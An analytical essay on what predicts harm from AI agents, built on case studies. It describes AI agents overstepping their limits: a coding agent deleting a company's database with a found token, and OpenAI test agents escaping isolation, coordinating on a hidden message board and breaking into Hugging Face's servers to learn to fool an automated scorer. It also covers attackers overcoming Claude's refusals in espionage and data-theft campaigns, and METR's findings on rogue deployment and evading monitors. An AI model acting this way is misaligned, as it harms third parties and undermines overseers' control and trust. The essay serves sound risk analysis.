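In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

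Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few important points, such as before the agent broke into a network and before it took data out. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and then an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on a review. These approvals gave the spies real control over the agent, which they used only for their own purposes.

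A less capable agent would probably have done less harm. Even this one often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. But a well-funded state group could have hired more hackers to make up for a weaker agent.

Restricting the group's access to specialist software would have achieved little, because it relied mostly on freely available security tools. Tighter permissions inside the victims' networks might have helped more, by limiting what each stolen password gave access to. Changing who controlled the agent would have had the largest effect. A security firm running the same agent on a client's network, with the client's consent, could have used the results to repair weaknesses.

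The evidence for this case comes almost entirely from one company, Anthropic. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic released no technical traces that others could look for in their own systems, and that independent researchers disputed the company's account for that reason.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A similar attack in Mexico is better documented because investigators recovered files from the attacker's servers. According to Check Point Research, one operator broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI executed 5,317 commands, or about five for each prompt.

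Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group rather than one person, and reports that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to interpret the stolen data, which included 195 million identities and tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has far fewer than 195 million people, so that figure presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

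The harm to the people in those records is less clear than the size of the theft. According to Claims Journal (2026), investigators did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the data. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

Claude questioned or refused some requests throughout the campaign, though the attackers overcame its initial resistance in about 40 minutes. Each refusal limited the attackers' control over Claude, and consistent refusals would have made the agencies safer.

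The agencies could also have reduced the harm by limiting the agent's access. The attack exploited at least 20 specific weaknesses, and repairing them would have kept the agent out of some systems. Without the AI, the same operator could still have attacked the nine agencies, but would have needed more time or more accomplices to break in and sort the results.

### One hacker before and after AI

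A South Korean case shows more directly how much capability adds, because the alleged ringleader stayed the same while his tools changed. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the ringleader and six others allegedly broke into about 90 organisations over 13 months and stole more than 8.2 million personal records. The victims included hospitals, universities and private tutoring schools, some of which held sensitive data about children.

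The ringleader began with ordinary software that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he added an AI coding agent and an autonomous system for testing network security. He then broke into 60 companies in 44 days. He had about 30 victims in the previous year or so, so his rate rose roughly 16-fold, from one victim every 12 days to more than one a day.

Part of the increase may have come from the hacker improving with practice or choosing easier targets, and the number of organisations does not measure how much each one lost. He also had about three years' experience carrying out mock attacks at a security company. Still, a 16-fold rise within weeks is hard to explain without the new tools.

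Without the AI, there would probably have been far fewer victims in those 44 days, but there would have been none if an honest person had been in charge of the same tools.

An operator can also rely on the agent for nearly all of the skill an attack requires. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who breached 14 companies by having AI agents do the work. An investigator who judged the danger by the novice's own ability would have missed it.

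### Who misuses the same model

A criminal and an honest programmer who use the same model with identical subscriptions have roughly the same capability available and much the same control over their agents. An inspector could not tell from the model's test scores or the presence of an operator which of the two is about to attack a hospital. The inspector would need to know what the operator wants or see what the agent is doing.

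When an operator is malicious, directing the agents better also seems to make the harm worse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors are no longer distinguished from low-risk ones by technical skill, but by orchestration. This roughly means how well they organise AI and other tools into a working operation.

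Capability is also a poor guide to which models criminals misuse, at least when the strongest models have stronger protection. Check Point Research cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2 working attacks on the Firefox browser and the later Claude Mythos produced 181. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, records malicious hacking with the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none with Mythos or its sister model Fable. In one case, a Russian-linked spy targeted more than 20 organisations. In another, criminals took data belonging to thousands of a software supplier's customers.

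Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what the stronger models can do in harmful hacking. The comparison shows that a developer's restrictions can make a model's underlying capability a poor predictor of the harm people do with it. It doesn't show that stronger models are safer, because the stronger models were also newer and Anthropic can only report misuse that it detects.

### A coding agent that deleted its own company's data

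In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent had no malicious operator. The founder, Jeremy Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds. Some customers could not operate without the software, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

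The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool. It came across a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it used a token (a digital key) it had found, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete live data.

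The hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation before carrying out the deletion, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data. At first, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, so the lasting loss was smaller than it first appeared. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be unreliable.

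The incident does not fit neatly into one part of the taxonomy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that failed by misinterpreting a routine task. Its operator, PocketOS, also failed by leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it. Railway neither ran the agent nor attacked it, but its choices made the mistake much more damaging.

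Limiting the agent's access would have been the surest protection. If the token had worked only for web domains, the agent could have made the same mistake without deleting anything. The effect of capability is harder to judge, because a weaker agent might have given up when it met the mismatch, and a stronger one might have checked the volume's contents before deleting it.

A more careful controller would have checked what the token allowed and kept a backup elsewhere. Watching the agent would not have been enough, because nobody can read a command, understand the danger and stop it within nine seconds. PocketOS would have had to require approval beforehand to have effective control over the deletion.

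### Obedient AI and the seizure of power

A controller with legal authority over an agent may be more dangerous than the spies and hackers, who had no right to do what they did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country.

Their argument starts from the fact that a leader who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, the leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this might happen:

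- Open loyalty: a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally.
- Secret loyalty: people inside an AI company build a hidden allegiance into systems that the army or government later uses.
- Exclusive access: a few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

When AI systems are openly loyal to a leader, tighter control makes the harm worse. An AI army that sometimes refused orders would be less dependable in a coup than one that always obeyed. Obedience also makes the harm last longer, because the leader could use the same systems to weaken the courts, voters and rivals who might otherwise end it.

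When AI systems are secretly loyal to the insiders who built them, their official owner has nominal control but not effective control. An army with such systems would own them, give them their daily orders and believe that it could switch them off, but the insiders would have the final say.

Capability matters just as much to this argument. A leader could not replace an army with obedient agents that regularly misread routine tasks, and agents without weapons or access to government systems would not be much use either. The danger comes from the wrong person having firm control of powerful agents, and the same agents could help defend a constitution if someone else directed them.

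No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument is a forecast. It also assumes that rivals lack AI systems good enough to resist with. If several countries, companies and branches of government had comparable systems, controlling one system might not be enough to seize power.

A more difficult objection to the remedy is that an AI system that refuses orders it judges illegitimate is no longer fully under its operator's control, and it might refuse legitimate orders by mistake. Davidson and his co-authors propose clear rules against helping anyone to seize power illegitimately, checks for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of access to the most powerful systems. These measures divide control among several parties so that no single person can misuse all of it, rather than giving AI systems general independence.

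Chocron and colleagues would presumably class a leader who staged such a coup as a malicious operator. But their preferred remedy relies on an authority, such as the police, that can have the operator identified and the agent shut down, and after a successful coup that authority would answer to the operator.

### Closing accounts and finding operators

Someone who thinks control matters most could reply that it limited the damage in several of these cases. After detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic mapped it over ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. This probably shortened the campaign, though nobody knows how many intrusions it prevented. In South Korea, a group demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 of its victims. The police detained the alleged ringleader and referred him to prosecutors, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over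 AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). If an agent had no operator, the police would have nobody to question or prosecute.

The reply is sound, but the control that helped in the espionage case was Anthropic's rather than the operator's. The spies could have stopped their agent at any time and chose not to. Anthropic could stop it because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, a safeguard that open-weight models on private machines lack. This outside control matters more because victims seldom notice that an AI is attacking them. Check Point Research found that all the operations it documented were discovered through the attackers' own security mistakes or monitoring by AI companies.

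Account bans also have limits. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Mexican breach, but the attacker remained unidentified. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later tracked what appears to be the same campaign, which was still active in April 2026 and had working servers in June. Criminals also steal the keys that businesses use to pay for AI services. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account would also have cut off the key's owner.

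An attacker who uses several models can lose access to one and continue with the others. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used models from three developers. On 8 October, the authorities were still trying to identify the hackers, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

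Holding someone responsible for an agent's harm requires finding them first. A victim can see what the agent does, but only the company that supplies the model can see whose account it runs on, and that company can't see the damage. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the agent's actions to an account by planting a marker, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. The model company then searches its logs for that marker within a short period.

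This method worked almost perfectly when operators did not try to evade it. In a harder test with a hacking agent, software that had the full list of possible markers rewrote the web pages before the agent read them. The method still identified the right session 84% of the time. It also wrongly matched about 4% of unmarked sessions, so a search through 1,000 similar sessions would flag about 38 innocent ones. A company would need other evidence before it closed an account or gave the police a name. The method does not cover agents that run entirely on their operators' own machines, because no outside company holds the logs.

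## Agents that nobody controls and that do little harm

A few real agents have run for days or weeks without anyone in effective control, and most of them did little damage. This supports the view that capability matters more than control if the agents lacked the money, skill or access to do more harm. The support is weaker if they did little damage because their tasks were harmless or they were lucky.

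### An account its makers could not enter

On 29 October 2024, a team from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots launched TEE_HEE, an agent with sole control of an account on the social network X and of a cryptocurrency wallet. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* explains that the team wanted to prove that no human was secretly writing an AI's posts. No one could prove this about Terminal of Truths, the agent whose token holding rose above $1 million, because a person had to copy and post its output by hand.

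TEE_HEE ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The team gave the program the passwords to an email account and an X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery option, then replaced both passwords with new ones that never left the protected area. It also removed any phone number, connected app or open session that might have let the team back in. The wallet's secret key also stayed in the protected area. The hardware issued a signed certificate so outsiders could check which program was running.

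The agent posted every 30 minutes. After seven days, or about 336 posts, the program was due to release the passwords to the team.

During that week the team could not direct TEE_HEE, but could still stop it by switching off the single machine it ran on. X could also have suspended its account, and OpenRouter, the service through which it used a language model outside the protected area, could have cut it off.

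The experiment doesn't seem to have hurt anyone directly, though other people used it to make money. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* reports that 34 minutes after the team announced the agent, a stranger created a cryptocurrency token named after the technology. According to the headline of ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*, the token passed 40 million, presumably in dollars of market value, within six hours. Late buyers may well have lost money, but neither the agent nor its makers created the token.

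### Agents with their own wallets

Developers can also avoid relying on a single machine, which made TEE_HEE easy to stop. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between two projects, ElizaOS and Oasis, that lets people run agents in protected hardware across a decentralised network. These agents can hold cryptocurrency and launch smart contracts. Marino and Juels's main example of the danger, an agent that starts a pyramid scheme nobody can shut down, is hypothetical.

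In both recorded losses, those of Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt, the agent's owner could not reverse the payment. The harm could not exceed the money in the wallet, which fits the argument that harm depends on an agent's means.

### Unwatched agents on a dormant wiki

The documented case closest to an inattentive owner leaving agents running involves OpenAI. On 24 May 2026, agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Thousands of them used the wiki to trade answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

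According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a human moderator cleaned up the spam on 2 June, but activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, and resumed only briefly on 1 and 2 July.

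Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports a total of more than 15,000 edits and says they went undetected until late August. The moderator had noticed the spam within nine days, so probably its source was still unknown. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents were its own.

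Independent researchers then found traces of the agents on at least 12 more websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, describes several:

- A chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher received almost 30 edits.
- Text-sharing sites carried more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.
- Agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which put somebody's access key into a public log.
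- Agents searched the web for access keys that people had left exposed and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The statistics were public, and the agents had only bypassed restrictions on automated access.

OpenAI owned these agents, had set their tasks and could presumably have stopped them. It is less clear whether anyone there was watching what they did on other people's websites. Some experts also doubt that nobody was directing the agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents communicated because their training rewarded it (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). If so, OpenAI did direct the agents, but towards behaviour it had not foreseen.

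### Why the harm stayed small

The limits on harm were different in each case.

| Agents | What limited the harm | What could have made it serious |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | One new account, a new wallet and a seven-day term | A large following and a scam to promote |
| Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt | The amount in each wallet | Access to customers' money |
| OpenAI's agents on the wiki | A harmless task, and keys that opened only public data | Keys to private or essential systems |

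TEE_HEE fits the view that an agent's means matter more than control, but it is weak evidence that control is unimportant. An agent with almost no means will look harmless whether or not control matters. Suppose TEE_HEE could have done $1 of damage an hour. Left alone for seven days, it would have done $168 of damage, while an attentive owner might have stopped it after the first hour, when it had done $1. Control would have made a 168-fold difference, but nobody would have noticed either loss.

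OpenAI's agents are a better test because they had considerable means. They could find and use other people's keys, worked in large numbers, and had access to the open web. Someone who looked only at means would have expected far more harm from them than from TEE_HEE. Their task seems to explain much of the gap between expected and actual harm, since an agent looking up cancer statistics has little reason to damage anything.

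Limited access probably also helps explain why the agents on the FBI site did little harm. They used keys that strangers had left exposed, and those keys happened to open figures that anyone could request. The coding agent at PocketOS similarly found a key and used it without permission, but that key could delete the company's live database.

### Harmless agents are seldom counted

These cases cannot show how often an uncontrolled agent is harmless, because few people report an agent that causes no trouble. A forgotten chatbot that still gives out a closed shop's opening hours, for example, would not make the news. Incident databases have the same bias. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, lists the wiki case on the grounds that the agents directly caused harm. The entry's AI-written summary also gives the wrong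 year, 2024, so such records can be unreliable even about the cases they include.

Selective reporting could greatly exaggerate how often uncontrolled agents do harm. Suppose there are 10,000 uncontrolled agents, of which 100 do harm. If people report half of the harmful agents and one in a thousand of the others, the record will contain 50 harmful agents and about 10 harmless ones. About 83% of the agents in the record would be harmful, compared with 1% of all uncontrolled agents.

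The record can also understate harm, because an agent that does harm quietly may look harmless or never be noticed. Volunteers could trace the wiki agents because wikis keep a public history of edits. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can see much less when an agent runs entirely on a private machine. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, told ABC News that an agent might run on hardware paid for by people who do not know it is there. If it used little power and broke nothing, they might never find out.

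Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that were related to scheming, meaning that an AI system seemed to pursue a goal covertly. People are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one, so these figures can't show how often AI systems behave this way in ordinary use. Most of these users can also close the program, so the count provides little evidence about agents that nobody can stop.

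Bollinger and colleagues also say that they could not test their detection methods on real cases of AI operating outside human control, because nobody had confirmed any. One threat they describe is an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources for itself, which they say has not yet appeared in the wild. Their paper is dated 23 June 2026, the day after the main wave of wiki edits stopped. The wiki agents don't match the description of that threat, but thousands of them had been misusing a public website for weeks before researchers identified them. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

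In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into systems and got out of the environments meant to contain them, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. Without any confirmed full escapes, nobody can calculate the average harm an escaped agent does.

### The Morris worm

Computer worms provide older evidence about programs that nobody controls. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The worm could only carry out the methods Morris had written into it, so it was not an AI agent by any modern definition.

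The US Congress's auditing office (GAO, 1989) found that the first reports of the worm came at 9 p.m., and that by early the next morning it had infected thousands of computers, including some at NASA, Berkeley and MIT. The worm slowed them down by copying itself repeatedly, but did not alter files or steal data.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected to the internet. GAO traces this figure to somebody applying MIT's estimated infection rate of a tenth to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users across the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

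The same researcher estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly in staff time and lost computing. The lower figure is too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500.

Morris had no way to recall the worm. The FBI's history of the case, *The Morris Worm*, recounts that he told two friends it was out of control. He asked one of them to send an anonymous apology with instructions for removing the worm, but few people received the message in time because the worm had disrupted the network. A friend said that Morris had intended a harmless experiment and that a programming error had caused the spread.

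Other people stopped the worm. Many sites disconnected their computers, university experts worked out how it operated, and researchers at Berkeley published fixes by late the following night. Most sites were free of it within two days. Computer experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks, so the damage was limited partly by Morris's design choices.

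The courts still punished Morris for releasing a program he could not stop. His sentence included a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service.

### A worm with a small AI model

The University of Toronto worm that Guan and colleagues built is a more recent example, though only in a laboratory. The team wanted to test the common assumption that small open-weight models are too weak to do real damage. According to U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, people often play down the risk from these models for that reason.

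Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week with no human involvement. It copied itself to fewer machines, an average of 62% of the 33, probably because it could enter some machines but not use them to run a copy.

This worm infected a much larger share of its network than the Morris worm did, but that is weak evidence that it was more powerful, because nobody was defending the Toronto machines. The Morris worm spread through a network of about 60,000 computers, many of which it could not infect, while the people managing them tried to stop it.

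The Morris worm had a fixed set of attack methods, so people could stop it by repairing a few faults. The Toronto worm chose its attacks as it went, so after one repair it might just try another attack. If that also holds against active defenders, capability could make an uncontrolled program harder to stop.

### Whether reach explains these cases better

The Morris worm had much less general ability than OpenAI's agents on the wiki, but it did far more damage. A prediction based on capability alone would have wrongly ranked the agents as more harmful.

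Reach predicts harm better than either control or capability. If the Harvard researcher's highest estimates for losses and infections go together, the worm cost about $3,300 per infected machine. At that rate, it could have done at most $110,000 of damage on a network of 33 computers, against $10 million on the internet of 1988, although its skill would have been the same. A cybersecurity firm's faulty software update in 2024 also reached many machines. According to ABC News, it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, although it had no intelligence and a company had sent it out deliberately.

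But reach alone doesn't make an agent harmful. OpenAI's agents could visit almost any public website, and mostly left messages there. Harm also depends on what kind of access a program gets to each system and what it does there. Posting on wikis is very different from taking over the same number of computers.

Reach is also hard to measure in advance, as it was with NotPetya. To predict the damage from the Morris worm, someone would have needed to know how many computers had the faults it exploited, and nobody knew that. If reach is defined as whatever a program turns out to affect, it will always seem to explain the harm afterwards.

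Capability is also part of the explanation, because turning those faults into access took skill. In 1988, Morris had that skill and built it into his worm before releasing it. The Toronto worm relied on its model for some of that skill while it ran, so testing the model could have given some warning of how far the worm might spread.

Control still matters when an agent has wide reach. An hour after the first reports of the Morris worm, people had seen it at several sites, and by morning it had infected thousands of computers. If Morris had been able to switch it off at 10 p.m., it might never have infected most of those computers.

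## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI owned the agents, had set their tasks and could have switched them off at any time, but for more than a week nobody there knew about the attack. The agents also ran on some of the most capable models in existence, so the incident can be used to test both control and capability as predictors of harm.

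### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products to see what the models could do at their best. Most agents were supposed to work alone, in an isolated environment with no internet access.

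The technical controls around that environment failed. Agents began leaving each other messages on an improvised board, and from 8 July some could reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

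The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

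Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. Early reports said the agents wanted to steal the test answers, but within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

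The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A malicious attacker could probably have done much more damage with the same access, for example by altering files that other companies download.

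### An attacker with no known owner

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed the attack on an "autonomous AI agent system" and said the company did not know which model was behind it. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions, but both guesses were wrong.

OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed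 its involvement on 21 July.

For those five days, an outsider could only guess whether anyone controlled the attacker. Hugging Face could more easily judge what the attacker was able to do, because it had a log of the attacker's actions. Victims will often know more about what an attacker can do than about whether anyone controls it.

OpenAI's ownership of the agents did not prevent the attack, but it helped a great deal afterward because the company could act quickly once it knew the agents were its own. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, though it found one more version on 29 July. It also gave outside investigators about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging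 Face breach* (2026).

### What an inspector could have known on 7 July

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after fixing a security problem. Suppose an inspector had visited that day to predict whether the agents would harm anyone outside the company.

| What the inspector checks | Finding on 7 July | Likely forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the agents and sets their tasks | Little harm |
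| Permissions | Most agents have no internet access | Little harm |
| Capability | The models are among the best in existence at hacking | Serious harm is possible |
| Effective control | Agents have already broken the rules, and nobody is monitoring their reasoning | Serious harm is fairly likely |

An inspector who looked only at ownership or relied on the list of permissions would have been wrong. The agents were permitted little access but gained much more through skill. A weaker agent would probably have stayed within the same environment, so the agents' capability was a good reason to distrust the permissions.

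But if the inspector had judged by capability alone, he or she would have had to give the same warning about every agent that used these models, including those doing harmless work. Even in the ExploitGym tests, the 700 agents that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched on several models.

Effective control would have been a better guide to which of OpenAI's capable agents to worry about. The company already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but OpenAI says they did not run on these tests. The inspector could have learned this on 7 July by asking.

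OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI had also not acted on an earlier alert.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident describe a series of warning signs:

- **12 May:** An agent in training left a message asking other agents for a missing file.
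- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw an agent using the message board.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, but decided that they did not need to stop it.
- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator-level access to it, took it offline and made repairs.
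- **8 July:** A day after the tests resumed, agents set up a new message board.

OpenAI had nominal control throughout, but its effective control was already weakening in May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how important the messages were. They had the power to stop the tests but did not know why they should. The staff who responded on 27 June had that power and much of the relevant knowledge, but made the wrong decision.

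At the time of the incident, a test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Speed mattered as much as judgement. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had spread from one server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so even an alarm the next day would have come too late to prevent much of the intrusion.

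The agents could also have weakened OpenAI's control further. Axios reports that they were able to read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An agent that can get into the system that monitors it may be able to use its capability to reduce control over it. An inspector who scored control and capability separately, and only once, would miss this interaction.

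The warnings in May and June are evidence about both the agents' propensity to misbehave and the control over them, because each one recorded that agents had broken the rules and that nobody had put a lasting stop to it. A better-behaved model might have caused no trouble in the same poorly monitored tests. A forecaster can use the warnings without separating propensity from control, but OpenAI had to separate them when it chose a remedy. It decided to work on both the models' training and the monitoring.

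### Which agents joined

The incident also allows some comparisons between agents in the same tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

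Contact with other agents also influenced what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

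The conditions in which the model ran made the largest difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

This comes close to comparing agents with similar means under different control, a comparison missing from the argument for means. The model's underlying skill was presumably the same in both conditions, but its behaviour was very different. However, OpenAI mainly changed how it directed the model, not who could stop it. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can" fall this much, so the usual effect may be smaller.

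The incident offers no equally good comparison for capability. The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were similar in size, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most of the attackers ran the research model, but this is little evidence that it was more prone to attack unless we know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Nobody has published a test of a much weaker model under the same conditions.

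### METR's assessment earlier in the year

METR had already warned that AI companies might lose control of their internal agents. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they stood in February and March. Its main finding was that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The assessment also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

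80,000 Hours explains the finding in terms of means, motive and opportunity. An agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for was allowed to use, and hide this from a casual check. It might want the extra computing power to finish a hard task before its allowance ran out. Gaps in monitoring gave it the opportunity.

METR did not think agents could make such a deployment robust. To survive for weeks, agents would have to avoid several kinds of monitoring without making a serious mistake, and they made obvious ones. Some tried to hide commands in a code that the AI monitors could easily read. When METR's researcher at Anthropic wrote 16 good and 16 bad strategies for evading the company's monitoring, Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell which were good. The researcher expected a hostile model at the company to get caught within days, or weeks at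 most.

The July incident fits METR's account of motive and opportunity well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI was not monitoring their reasoning. But it was not quite the kind of deployment METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running. The agents did not need to steal computing power, since OpenAI had given some of them enough to work for days. Ngo expected deployed models to have this advantage over escaped ones, and the agents used it to attack another company without having to find somewhere else to run.

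The evidence on robustness is mixed. Agents rebuilt their message board a day after the tests resumed, which suggests that clearing it had not removed their tendency to create one. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Yet OpenAI ended most of the activity within days of discovering it. The agents put a lot of effort into deceiving the automated scorer and little into hiding from people, so nobody knows how long they could have lasted if they had tried harder to hide.

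METR's assessment was also out of date by July. OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June, after METR's assessment period. If time horizons were already doubling every 3.6 months, they would have slightly more than doubled between mid-March and mid-July. Capability assessments may need to be renewed every few months, and control assessments whenever a company changes its models or tests.

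### How often such incidents happen

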